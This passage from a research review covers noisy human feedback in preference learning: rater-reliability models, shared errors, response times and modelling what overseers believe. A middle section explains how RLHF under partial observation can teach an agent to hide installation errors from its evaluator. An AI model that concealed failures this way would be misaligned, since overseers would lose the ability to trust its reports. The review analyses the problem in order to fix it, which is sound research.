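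In this formula, each extra unit of skill multiplies the odds of being right by about 2.7 on every item. That can't describe a question on which expertise is no help. Adding an interaction between skill and item solves the problem:

P(right) = σ(a × skill − difficulty)

The slope, a, belongs to the item. When a is 1, this is the original formula.

| Kind of item | a | Difficulty | Rater with skill 0 | Rater with skill 2 |
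|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill helps | 1 | 0 | 50% right | 88% right |
| Misleads everyone equally | 0 | 1.4 | 20% right | 20% right |
| Misleads skilled raters more | −1 | 0 | 50% right | 12% right |

Chess positions also differ in slope, which is how steeply the odds of success change with a player's rating. In Bilalić and colleagues' smothered-mate position, the slope was more than twice as steep as in their later problems. Anderson and colleagues found some positions where the slope was close to zero, and in their skill-anomalous positions it was negative, meaning higher-rated players did worse.

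Preference datasets have too few raters per pair to estimate a separate slope for each item, but a developer can reduce the number of parameters by making slope and difficulty depend on features that many items share, such as subject or tone. Another option is to restrict the possible slopes, but this can exclude the items that matter most. Whitehill and colleagues' model, GLAD, multiplies a rater's skill by the item's ease, which is always positive. Anyone with positive skill is then right more than half the time on every item, with accuracy approaching one half on the hardest items, so the model cannot represent a question that most competent raters get wrong.

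### Changing the slope of the preference model

In preference data, the quality gap between the two answers plays much the same part as an item's ease, because raters usually find it easier to choose between a good answer and a terrible one than between two decent ones. The Bradley–Terry model already includes that gap. To let reliability vary, researchers multiply the gap by a slope:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(slope × (r(A) − r(B)))

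With a gap of 2, a rater with a slope of 1 has an 88% chance of preferring the better answer. The chance is 73% for a slope of 0.5 and 50% for a slope of 0. A rater with a negative slope tends to prefer the worse answer.

Researchers differ over what should determine the slope. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* estimates one competence for each crowdworker along with the items' scores. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 workshop paper, adjusts the Bradley–Terry model by how well an annotator's feedback should match their true preferences, given what they know and can judge. In tests where annotators were likely to be unreliable, the resulting preference models gave more weight to factual accuracy than those built with existing methods. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) describes another method, RAPL, which estimates the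 reliability of individual judgements and uses these estimates to weight reward model training. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to assess the likelihood that a cognitive bias affected each comparison, and sets the slope accordingly.

Lowering the slope reduces a comparison's influence, but it also increases the estimated quality gap that best fits a given majority. When 60% of raters prefer a fluent wrong answer, a slope of 1 puts that answer ahead by 0.41. If a developer who distrusts these raters sets the slope to 0.5, the best-fitting lead doubles to 0.81. A positive slope assumes that even poor judges prefer the better answer more often than not, so a 60% majority among them implies a larger difference in quality than the same majority among good judges.

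The method can still work because a reward model learns general patterns from many comparisons. When two answers have equal scores, a comparison with a slope of 0.5 changes those scores half as much as one with a slope of 1. Comparisons by people who checked the facts can therefore determine what the model learns about fluency and accuracy. If the data contain no such reliable comparisons, the unreliable ones still determine which way the scores move.

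### Labels that flip

Another approach assumes that the rater forms a sound preference and that something then reverses the label, such as a distraction or a wrong click. If p is the probability of a label without any reversal and ε is the probability of a flip, the label appears in the data with probability:

(1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p)

If p is 90% and ε is 20%, this gives 74%. Under this model, the probability can't exceed 80% however large the difference in quality, because raters misclick on easy items too. A rater with a low positive slope, by contrast, will almost always label correctly if the difference is large enough. The flip model is therefore better for lapses of attention, and the slope model for raters who have trouble perceiving differences in quality.

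In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) let the flip rate ε vary by item, whereas earlier methods assumed one rate for the whole dataset. They predict ε from the lengths of the two answers, how probable the text is under the language model, and the model's implicit scores for the answers. If the predicted ε is 50%, training ignores the label, and above 50% it pushes the model towards the answer the rater rejected. They built this into direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

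To test it, they reversed up to 40% of the labels in existing datasets, choosing which ones by a formula based on features of the answers. The table shows how often a small language model then ranked the preferred answer higher in unaltered test pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset.

| Labels reversed | Ordinary DPO | Best other method | Item-dependent flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2% | 70.8% | 73.1% |
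| 20% | 58.6% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 54.1% | 70.8% |

The gain is large when the flips follow a formula, but real errors are unlikely to be so regular. The simulated flips came from the same family of formulas that the method fits, although Xu and colleagues made the test harder by letting the method use only the answers' lengths. With no added flips, accuracy was about 5 points higher than with ordinary DPO, but an AI judge did not rate the trained model's answers any higher. Even this comparison is weak evidence about human error, because UltraFeedback's preferences come from AI systems.

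The features also limit the method because they stay the same when the two answers are swapped. The model can learn that raters err more when the answers differ greatly in length, but not that they err towards the longer one. Researchers have reported this kind of bias in real raters.

Xu and colleagues prove that training recovers the solution for clean labels if the flip probabilities are right, and that the flip probabilities converge if the preference model is already right. Neither proof shows that training will correct both if both start out wrong.

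Some robust methods don't estimate flip rates. *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, 2026) uses a loss function in which the penalties for a label and its opposite always add up to the same constant. If a fraction ε of labels flip at random, the expected penalty is (1 − 2ε) times the original plus a constant, so the best solution stays the same as long as ε is below one half. The resulting reward keeps answers in the right order, and the method matched or beat existing robust methods when noise was high. But this guarantee fails on any kind of item that raters get wrong more often than right, because ε exceeds one half there.

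### Reliability-guided training on real labels

Huang and colleagues fitted Dawid and Skene's model to real human labels from MultiPref, whose 227 annotators are identifiable, and from the parts of HelpSteer2 that record disagreement. Each label was A, B or a tie. They discarded pairs whose most probable answer was a tie and gave the remaining pairs more weight when reliable raters agreed. If all raters are equally reliable, a unanimous vote gets a weight of about 0.88 and a 3–2 vote about 0.51.

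They then measured how often an AI judge preferred the trained models to older GPT-4 models. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, a Llama 3 model trained with DPO on MultiPref improved from 43.7% to 46.6%, while a Qwen2.5 model fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. On the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, the largest gain was from 69.1% to 85.4%, with a different training method, SimPO. Most other changes were small improvements.

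Neither dataset has gold labels, so these gains don't show that the method identified the raters' errors. The share of pairs classed as ties and so left out of training rose from 12% to 29% in MultiPref and from 12% to 32% in HelpSteer2. Zhang and colleagues found that most disagreements in these datasets reflect differences in taste, so the method may help mainly by removing pairs with no agreed answer.

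The HelpSteer2 results also suggest that much of the benefit doesn't depend on knowing who is reliable. That dataset doesn't identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of labels as if it were one person. They argue that the positions behave differently enough to serve as substitutes. Most results improved even though these "raters" were not individual people. Even in MultiPref, the lowest reliability scores belonged mostly to annotators with too few labels for their error rates to be estimated well.

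Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so agreement between raters can't be measured. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) instead checks each label against the language model being trained. Suppose a rater with an estimated reliability of 80% picks A, but the model gives A a 30% chance of being better. The probability that the label is correct is (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2), or 63%. Training then counts the label as 63% for A and 37% for B, and the rater's reliability is updated to the average probability that their labels are correct.

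RE-PO raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by up to 7 percentage points, and Cao and colleagues also report gains on MultiPref. Their proof that RE-PO recovers each rater's true reliability assumes that the language model's probabilities already match the true preferences. In practice, the model learns from the same raters, so if most of them favour confident answers, RE-PO will rate those who checked the facts as less reliable.

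### When raters share an error

Suppose three raters judge a large set of pairs of answers. On 80% of the pairs, each rater is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. On the remaining 20%, all three make the same mistake, perhaps because one answer repeats a widespread misconception.

Each rater is right on 90% of the ordinary pairs, which make up 80% of the total, and on none of the misleading pairs, so each is right 0.8 × 90% = 72% of the time. A rater is the lone dissenter on 9% of the ordinary pairs and agrees with the majority on the other 91%. The raters all agree on the misleading pairs. Overall, each rater agrees with the majority 0.8 × 91% + 0.2 × 100%, or about 93%, of the time. A manager who measured accuracy by agreement would overestimate these raters' accuracy by about 21 percentage points.

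Dawid and Skene's model does no better. If A and B are the right answer equally often, and raters mistake A for B as often as B for A, the model fits these votes perfectly by giving each rater an accuracy of 92%. The true accuracy is 72%, but a statistician could not detect the error from the residuals.

| Vote | Share of pairs | Model's confidence in the majority | Majority actually right |
|---|---|---|---|
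| Three to none | 78% | 99.9% | 74% |
| Two to one | 22% | 92% | 90% |

The unanimous verdicts are less reliable than the split ones, because raters agree on every misleading pair. A training method that gives extra weight to unanimous votes, such as Huang and colleagues', would favour the less reliable verdicts here.

Hiring more raters barely helps. The majority is right on 78% of pairs with three raters and 79% with five, and its accuracy can never exceed 80%. With 25 raters, we could at least tell from the votes that there are two kinds of pair, since raters would be unanimous on every misleading pair and on only 7% of the ordinary ones. But the votes would look the same if the misleading pairs were instead very easy ones that everyone got right.

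Hosseini and colleagues analyse the same ambiguity for whole datasets. Their method gives each rater a slope that can be negative, so it can learn from someone who is consistently wrong by reversing their labels. But reversing every score and every slope leaves the probability of every label unchanged. It is therefore impossible to tell from the labels alone whether most raters are good and a few are saboteurs, or most are bad and a few are honest dissenters. Hosseini and colleagues therefore assume that reliable raters outnumber adversarial ones. Under that assumption, their method found the right direction in about 99% of simulated cases. In the three-rater example, the assumption fails on 20% of the pairs.

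Gold labels resolve the ambiguity because they don't depend on the raters' agreement. The fitted model implies about one mistake in 1,600 unanimous verdicts, while the true rate is about one in four. If the developer checked ten unanimous verdicts at random, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. With 200 checks, they could estimate the error rate to within about 6 percentage points.

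To predict which unchecked verdicts are wrong, we need to use the gold labels to find what the mistakes have in common, not just how often they happen. Suppose 40% of the pairs contain an assertive answer, and these include all the misleading pairs. The gold labels would then show that unanimous verdicts are right only 42% of the time on pairs with an assertive answer, but more than 99% of the time on the rest. If the pattern held for new pairs, an error model that included tone could predict which verdicts on them were more likely to be wrong.

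The gold labels must also come from someone who doesn't share the misconception. A developer who took them from a second panel of similar raters would find almost no errors in the unanimous verdicts.

Simulations suggest that methods designed for noisy labels can fail when errors follow a pattern. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise In Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* made mistakes in feedback on simulated control tasks depend on particular features of what the rater saw. In some of these settings, a leading noise-robust method learned significantly worse. These results don't show how often human raters share errors. Measuring that would require several independent labels and a gold label on each of many items.

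### Confidence, response times and repeated questions

A rater's confidence could help separate guesses from considered judgements. Huang and colleagues removed the least confident labels from MultiPref before training a model with DPO. The model's Arena-Hard win rate rose from 43.7% to 45.2%, about half the gain from their own method, but its raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell slightly, from 39.5% to 38.7%. Confidence seems somewhat useful for choosing which labels to keep, though win rates measure the appeal of the trained model's answers, not the accuracy of the labels.

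The same expression of confidence also means different things from different people. In *WorldJen* (2026), seven annotators compared AI-generated videos, and the share of comparisons they marked "much better" ranged from 5.2% to 62.6%. They may still have agreed on which video was better. A developer who gave every "much better" the same extra weight would mostly be giving more influence to the annotators who used the phrase often, so confidence needs to be adjusted for each rater against gold labels. Jansen and colleagues' results suggest that weak raters have the least insight into their errors. If so, the adjustment will help least with weak raters, even though they need it most.

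Response time can be measured without asking raters to report anything. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses the finding that people often choose faster when their preference is stronger. Reading time varies across raters and answers, so the method compares response times only within groups of similar decisions, such as those made by one rater. It then trains the reward model to put a larger score gap between the chosen and rejected answers when the choice was faster.

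In tests with simulated choices and response times, ResponseRank needed 61% to 83% as much data as the ordinary Bradley–Terry model to perform equally well. Shuffling the times removed the benefit, so it came from the information in the times. But in the simulations, stronger preferences produced faster choices by design, and no raters hurried because they were bored or wanted to finish more tasks.

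A quick choice may reflect a strong preference that is still wrong. Anderson and colleagues' chess results support treating slow decisions as doubtful. But a rater misled by a fluent answer may choose it immediately, and ResponseRank would then score the wrong answer even further above the right one. If raters are quick and confident on the misleading pairs in the three-rater example, adding confidence and response times to the model will make it assign higher probabilities to the wrong verdicts.

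Asking the same question twice detects carelessness more directly. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) model a rater who either judges an item carefully or picks at random. They argue that comparing raters with an expert works badly when people have different tastes. Suppose 60% of people would prefer A to B. Two randomly chosen careful raters will agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, while a rater who picks at random will agree with anyone 50% of the time. Telling the two kinds of rater apart would therefore take a great many comparisons with the expert.

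A careful rater with settled tastes will usually repeat their choices, even when other people disagree. One *WorldJen* annotator judged all 750 pairs twice and gave the same answer 89.7% of the time, while different annotators agreed 66.9% of the time on average. Ghafouri and colleagues propose combining each rater's consistency across time, wording and order into a reliability score, and weighting their labels by that score in training. This would reduce the influence of people who click at random, but a rater who believes a misconception will probably repeat the mistake and receive full weight.

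## Modelling what the overseer knows and believes

A careful rater with sensible preferences can still reward bad work if they can't see the worst part of it. Methods that measure reliability by agreement between raters can't detect this, because raters who see the same incomplete record are likely to reach the same wrong verdict. Another approach is to model what the overseer thinks the AI did. If the overseer judges soundly but is wrong about what happened, someone who knows what the overseer believes can predict the error, and may be able to work out what the overseer would have said with all the facts.

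### An agent that hides an error

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens to RLHF when evaluators see only part of what an AI system does. In one example, an agent has to install graphics drivers on a user's computer and then CUDA, software that lets programs run calculations on a graphics card. The evaluator sees only a log. After installing the drivers, the agent can stop, try to install CUDA normally, or try with a setting that hides error messages. If the agent hides errors and the installation fails, the log looks exactly as it would if the agent had stopped after installing the drivers.

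Suppose the evaluator values a full installation at 11, stopping after the drivers at 1, a visible failure at −4 and a hidden failure at −9. (Lang and colleagues let the extra penalty for hiding a failure vary, and here it is 5.) When CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the evaluator thinks there is an 80% chance that the agent stopped after the drivers and a 20% chance that it hid a failure. The evaluator therefore values such a log at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−9) = −1.

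| What the agent did | What the log shows about CUDA | True value | Value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed CUDA | Success | 11 | 11 |
| Stopped after the drivers | Nothing | 1 | −1 |
| Failed visibly | An error | −4 | −4 |
| Failed and hid the error | Nothing | −9 | −1 |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the evaluator prefers the hidden failure to the visible one with probability σ(−1 − (−4)) = σ(3), or about 95%, even though the hidden failure is the worst of the four outcomes. The evaluator has the right values and calculated correctly from the available evidence.

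These preferences can teach the agent to hide errors. If installation succeeds half the time, trying normally is worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5 on average, and the evaluator sees the same value. Trying with errors hidden is actually worth 1, but to the evaluator it looks worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−1) = 5. Ordinary RLHF assumes that the evaluator saw everything, so it trains the agent towards the policy that looks best.

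A more suspicious evaluator would prevent this. With these values, hiding errors looks better than reporting them only if the evaluator puts the chance of a hidden failure below 50%. In general, the threshold is 5 / (5 + extra penalty), so an evaluator who strongly dislikes hidden failures needs less suspicion to discourage them. When Lang and colleagues trained agents on simulated feedback, they switched between hiding and reporting errors exactly at the predicted threshold.

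The evaluator makes this error because they don't know the agent's policy. Someone who knew that this agent always tried to install CUDA with errors hidden would recognise a silent log as a sign of failure. Lang and colleagues show that if the evaluator knows the policy and reasons perfectly about the environment, the policy's apparent value equals its true value on average, but they consider that case unrealistic.

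### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing the agent's policy with the best one available, based on how much the evaluator overestimates or underestimates outcomes. Overestimation is the amount by which an outcome looks better to the evaluator than it is, or zero if it looks worse. Underestimation is the reverse. Both are averaged over the outcomes the policy produces.

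A policy shows deceptive inflation if it increases overestimation and looks better to the evaluator than the best policy does. In the example, hiding errors raises average overestimation from 0 to 4 and apparent value from 3.5 to 5. The definition doesn't require the agent to intend to deceive.

A policy shows overjustification if it reduces underestimation but is truly worse than the best policy. Suppose CUDA now has only a 10% chance of installing successfully, and the evaluator thinks a silent log has an 80% chance of concealing a failure. The agent should stop after the drivers, which is worth 1. But stopping produces a silent log, which the evaluator values at 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−9) = −7. Trying to install CUDA normally is worth only −2.5, but the evaluator also values it at −2.5, so RLHF favours it. The agent therefore makes an attempt that will probably fail, in order to show the evaluator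 that it isn't hiding a failure.

Suspicion therefore can't solve the problem by itself, because a suspicious evaluator gets pointless attempts instead of the hidden failures a trusting one gets. In this example, the agent ought to stop whenever the chance of success is above zero but below one third, but ordinary RLHF won't teach it to, however suspicious the evaluator is.

Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of the two failures occurs whenever RLHF selects a policy other than the truly best one. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees. A policy's apparent value minus its true value equals its average overestimation minus its average underestimation. Switching from the truly best policy to the best-looking one raises apparent value and lowers true value, so this difference grows. That can happen only if overestimation rises, underestimation falls,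 or both.

The result also covers DPO, because a model trained directly on the evaluator's comparisons learns from the same mistaken impressions.

### What the evaluator's beliefs can reveal

If developers knew what the evaluator believed on seeing each log, they could interpret the feedback correctly. They would attribute the 95% preference for the silent log to the evaluator's belief that the agent had probably stopped, not to a liking for hidden failures.

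Even if we know exactly what the evaluator believes, some of the evaluator's values may remain unknown. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had chosen to hide errors. If the evaluator thinks the two cases are equally likely, the feedback reveals only their average value, which is 11. Both could be worth 11, or a normal success could be worth 1 and a success with errors hidden 21. The feedback would be the same, but with the second pair of values, the best policy is to hide errors. Lang and colleagues call this remaining uncertainty the ambiguity.

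Lang and colleagues tested the idea with simulated evaluators in four versions of their installation examples. Ordinary RLHF missed the best policy in all four. RLHF that took account of the evaluators' beliefs found it in three, although the researchers attributed one of these successes to luck, because the feedback left the answer ambiguous. The environments were very small, and the researchers specified the beliefs themselves.

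Lang and colleagues also prove that when no ambiguity remains, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values. A rough belief model could therefore be useful, but their version requires a probability for every sequence of events that could have produced each log, and nobody reviewing thousands of lines of an agent's work thinks in those terms.

### Beliefs about features

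*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces these probabilities with the evaluator's beliefs about features, which are properties of the work that matter to the evaluator. Its example is an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes gave positive feedback when the hand was only in front of the ball. If developers know that an evaluator believed the hand had grasped the ball, they can treat the positive feedback as approval of grasping.

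A human belief model, as Lang and Forré define it, has four parts. The first is a list of features. The second, an "ontology", gives the actual strength of each feature in each piece of work. The third, a "feature belief function", gives the strength the person perceives. The fourth is the set of possible assignments of value to the features, which developers may be able to narrow in advance.

The true value of a piece of work and the person's rating of it then come from similar sums over the features:

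true value = sum of (actual strength × value of the feature)

rating = sum of (believed strength × value of the feature)

The values are the same in both equations, so developers who know the believed strengths can solve the second equation for the values and substitute them into the first. For example, suppose a reviewer cares whether a patch works and whether it has a security flaw. The reviewer spots a flaw in a short patch but misses the same flaw in a long one.

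| Patch | Actual features | Features the reviewer perceives | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Works, has a flaw | Works | 10 |
| Short | Works, has a flaw | Works, has a flaw | −10 |

The first rating shows that working code is worth 10 to this reviewer. The second shows that working code with a flaw is worth −10, so the flaw must be worth −20. The long patch is therefore worth 10 − 20 = −10 by the reviewer's own standards, although the reviewer rated it 10. This calculation corrects the mistake without anyone showing the reviewer the flaw in the long patch.

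Ordinary RLHF would get this wrong because it assumes that the reviewer noticed everything. If the reviewer rated long patches 10 whether or not they had flaws, RLHF would treat flaws in long patches as unimportant.

The ambiguity depends on what the reviewer has perceived. Without the short patch, the rating of 10 would be compatible with any value for the flaw, since the reviewer never believed there was one. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when the ratings determine the value of every possible piece of work. This holds if every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations the reviewer has perceived. For instance, if two features always occur together in the same proportion, the ratings need to determine only their combined value.

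So an overseer doesn't have to judge hard cases correctly, as long as easier cases show how much each relevant feature matters. But the method requires the developers to know that the long patch has a flaw and that the reviewer missed it. Lang and Forré also assume that people can give exact ratings that follow from their beliefs and values, but real raters score inconsistently.

### Using a model that only covers the true one

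Developers can't write down every feature a person cares about, so Lang and Forré study when a different belief model could replace the true one. The replacement must "cover" the true model, which means that whatever the person might value, it can reproduce both the resulting ratings and the resulting true values. If it is also complete, developers can use it to infer the correct value of every piece of work.

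Suppose the reviewer thinks only in terms of "security flaws", while the developers' model distinguishes injection flaws, which let an attacker slip commands into a program's input, from memory flaws. Adding the two kinds together gives the reviewer's single feature, so the developers' model covers the reviewer's, provided the sum also matches what the reviewer believes. It won't match if the reviewer misses a memory flaw but the developers model the reviewer as having seen it. Lang and Forré prove more generally that one model covers another if weighted sums of its features give the other's features and also fit the person's beliefs.

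Adding detail to a model makes it easier to cover the reviewer but harder to make the model complete. If the reviewer has rated patches with visible injection flaws but none with visible memory flaws, the reviewer's own coarse model is complete, because it doesn't distinguish between the two kinds. The more detailed model does, so the value of memory flaws remains unknown unless the developers get ratings of visible memory flaws or have a reason to assume that both kinds are equally bad. A model with millions of features might cover almost any reviewer but need an impractical amount of feedback.

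Lang and Forré propose building a covering model from large pretrained AI models, which already represent many features of text and code. Researchers can use tools called sparse autoencoders to break a language model's internal activity into features, some of which people can interpret. Lang and Forré see a connection to their own approach because sparse autoencoders also work by weighted sums. Roughly, the AI's features for the full record would represent what happened, and a version adapted to the evaluator's point of view would represent what the evaluator believes. Developers would learn the features' values from the second set and apply them to the first.

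The proposal could help with the hardest version of oversight, in which the AI has information its raters lack. If the AI's internal features already represented the flaw in the long patch, nobody would have to label it. But Lang and Forré present the proposal as preliminary and did not test it. It also requires an AI that can represent both the facts and the evaluator's mistakes, and a model that has detected the flaw might wrongly represent the reviewer as knowing about it too.

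### Why behaviour alone can't identify mistakes

A more general objection to inferring values from fallible people is that the same behaviour can reflect either a mistake or a preference. In the patch example, the reviewer's rating of 10 could mean that they missed the flaw, or that they saw it and didn't mind. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no amount of observation can distinguish the two without further assumptions.

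They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. The planner includes all the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour:

behaviour = planner(reward)

For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. For example, a rater who always chooses the more fluent of two answers could be any of the people below.

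| What the rater wants | How the rater chooses |
|---|---|
| True answers | Mistakes fluency for truth |
| Fluent answers | Chooses what they want, without error |
| The less fluent answers | Always chooses the opposite of what they want |
| Nothing in particular | Follows a fixed habit of choosing fluent answers |

All four make the same choices on every pair, so collecting more pairs can't distinguish them. The problem remains even if the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume. An AI could therefore predict every verdict a rater will give and still not know which verdicts are mistakes. The flipped scores and slopes in Hosseini and colleagues' reliability model are a special case of this problem.

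Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when several fit equally well, doesn't help here. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation has to contain enough information to generate the behaviour, and those in the last three rows of the table contain almost nothing more, so they are among the simplest available. Reversing both the reward and the planner also adds very little complexity, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

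Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation of a person's behaviour is probably more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify the size of each bias. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay, and the influence seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Their claim about complexity is a conjecture, and the formal results depend on choosing a reasonable programming language. Behaviour alone isn't enough to separate wants from errors, whether or not the conjecture is true and whichever language is chosen.

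The result matters less when the raters' job is to establish facts, because the developer can then use gold labels to identify their errors. The four raters in the table would have the same error rate, and their motives would matter only if the developer wanted to know how to correct them. But if the developer wants to learn what people value, there may be nothing to check the ratings against except what those people do and say.

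### Adding assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of inferring preferences. People routinely judge what others want and when they are mistaken, and these judgements often agree. To do this, people must share what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. An AI would need some of these assumptions too.

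Lang and Forré's framework makes strong assumptions of this kind. It takes the reviewer's beliefs as given and assumes that ratings follow from them, which leaves only the reviewer's values to infer. Developers could partly justify these assumptions by asking reviewers direct questions, such as whether the long patch has a security flaw. A reviewer who answers "no" probably missed the flaw. Answers are also behaviour, so interpreting them requires assuming that reviewers try to answer truthfully. Most people would accept that assumption more readily than one about how much a reviewer dislikes flaws.

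Another option is to study people on tasks where their goals are known, learn how they fall short, and assume they fall short in similar ways elsewhere. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tested whether a neural network could learn a person's way of planning from data. This sometimes led to better inferences than assuming the wrong bias. However, the network could only plan approximately, and this harmed the inferences far more than learning the bias improved them. The paper recommends combining data with what psychologists know about human biases. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) trains a model to infer the reward directly from flawed behaviour, without a separate planner.

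For overseers, the known-goal tasks would be items with gold labels, but the mistakes overseers make on these items may not recur on items nobody can check. For example, a reviewer may overlook flaws in long patches because of haste and in very difficult patches because of ignorance. A model fitted to the reviewer's mistakes on long patches would then mispredict the mistakes on difficult ones.

The person may also change. *Supervised Reward Inference* and most earlier methods treat people's habits as fixed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) instead infers preferences from someone who is still learning how to act on them. This better fits a new rater, whose early choices may be poor evidence of what they will prefer after a month of practice.

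### How much harm a wrong model does

Any model of a human overseer will be partly wrong. *Supervised Reward Inference* cites a 2022 theoretical result by Skalse and Abate that inferring a reward with an incorrect model of behaviour almost always produces an incorrect reward. However, a slightly incorrect reward can still be useful.

Hong and Bhatia (2022) showed in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a tiny bias in behaviour can be designed to cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. They also identified conditions, which they consider reasonable, under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the human model, and supported this with experiments on simulated and human data. Under those conditions, a more accurate human model leads to better inference, so developers don't have to wait for a perfect one. However,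 the conditions aren't guaranteed to hold when an AI is searching for its evaluators' weak points.

The kind of error in the model of the person also matters. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that if a person is only noisier or more consistent than the model assumes, the inferred reward has the wrong scale but still ranks outcomes correctly. Someone half as consistent as assumed appears to care half as much about everything. But in the installation example, a wrong assumption about what the evaluator saw changes the ranking, placing a hidden failure above a visible one.

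Developers can also be wrong about which options a person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a shopper who couldn't evaluate a cheaper product on its merits and bought the one in flashy packaging. A robot that doesn't know this will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the robot mistakes the person's choice for the worst one available and infers nearly the opposite of what the person wants. Similarly, when raters have to choose between two bad answers, their choice is little evidence of whether they approve of either, and a model that assumes they could have rejected both will misinterpret it.

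Human biases can even be informative when the observer models them correctly. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person near a dangerous hole with two different rewards beyond it. A rational person walks away from the hole whichever reward they prefer, so an observer learns nothing about their preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward they prefer, which reveals their preference. The same optimism would mislead an observer who assumed the person was rational. In the paper, using the wrong model of the person does much more damage than the person's irrationality.

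### Language models as simulated overseers

Lang and Forré's proposal needs an AI that can represent how a particular kind of person sees a piece of work. More generally, if a language model could imitate overseers accurately, developers could run it on new AI outputs and look for the ones that fool it.

As with the weakened chess engines, matching people's average performance isn't enough. If a human reviewer and a simulated one each misjudge 30% of items but their mistakes are unrelated, the simulation doesn't help predict which items the human will get wrong. A useful test has to compare mistakes item by item and check whether both chose the same wrong answer.

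Centaur is the most ambitious attempt to imitate human choices with a language model. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) call it a foundation model of human cognition. They built it by training a version of Meta's Llama on Psych-101, a collection of more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur learned from individual choices, including bad ones, and predicted the choices of people left out of its training data better than existing psychological models did. It also did well on some tasks that differed from its training tasks.

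Predicting individual choices well is better evidence that a model can simulate mistakes than matching average scores, because it requires some account of how people go wrong. But the experiments in Psych-101 mostly involved short tasks with a few options, such as choosing between gambles. Reviewing a long patch or a chatbot's medical advice depends much more on what the reader knows and notices, so Centaur's success on Psych-101 doesn't show that it could predict which security flaw a reviewer will miss.

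Critics object that Centaur predicts behaviour without explaining it. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanisms of thought. The paper adds that a system like Centaur could fit any behavioural data, including data that didn't come from people. If so, we can learn little from a good fit about what distinguishes human errors from others. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that matching people's outputs doesn't show that a system thinks as people do, and that Centaur's supporters assume it does without defending the assumption.

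Someone who only wants to know which verdicts to distrust could accept both criticisms and still use the predictions. The missing mechanism becomes a problem when conditions change, as it may with Maia's imitation of weak chess players. Lang and Forré's method also needs the internal features that represent a reviewer's beliefs, in addition to the reviewer's choices. A model could predict ratings accurately even if its internal features were not a reliable guide to what the reviewer noticed.

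Language models without this special training may overestimate how rational people are. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (2024), Ryan Liu and colleagues compared models including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus with a large set of human choices between gambles. The models' predictions and imitations of people's choices followed expected value, the average payoff of each gamble, more closely than people's actual choices did. The models also drew much the same conclusions from other people's decisions as human observers do, because people also tend to assume that others are rational. Newer models may do better.

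A simulated reviewer with the same bias could wrongly predict that the real reviewer in the patch example would notice the flaw in the long patch. The rating of 10 would then look like evidence that the reviewer didn't mind the flaw. The chess experts, who also already knew the answer, made a similar mistake when they overestimated how many players would find the shorter win.

Simulating ignorance is a further problem. Education researchers have studied it because they want artificial students for testing lessons and training teachers. *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?* (2025) asked language models to solve mathematics problems as low-ability students would. All the models struggled, including OpenAI's o1, then a leading reasoning model. A capable model that is simply told to act like a weaker reviewer may therefore catch mistakes that the weaker reviewer would miss.

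Training a model on examples of mistakes works better, but the model can then make those mistakes in cases where they don't apply. In *LLM-based Cognitive Models of Students with Misconceptions* (2024), Sonkar and colleagues trained language models on algebra solutions that contained specific misconceptions. The models learned the errors easily but became worse at problems to which the misconceptions didn't apply. Adding the right proportion of correct solutions to the training data largely solved this. The researchers could control that proportion because they had generated the solutions with a program and knew exactly where each misconception applied. Developers modelling overseers would have to work out where each mistake occurs from gold-labelled reviews, including enough items that the reviewers got right to show where it doesn't.

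## How training on human judgement shifts the errors

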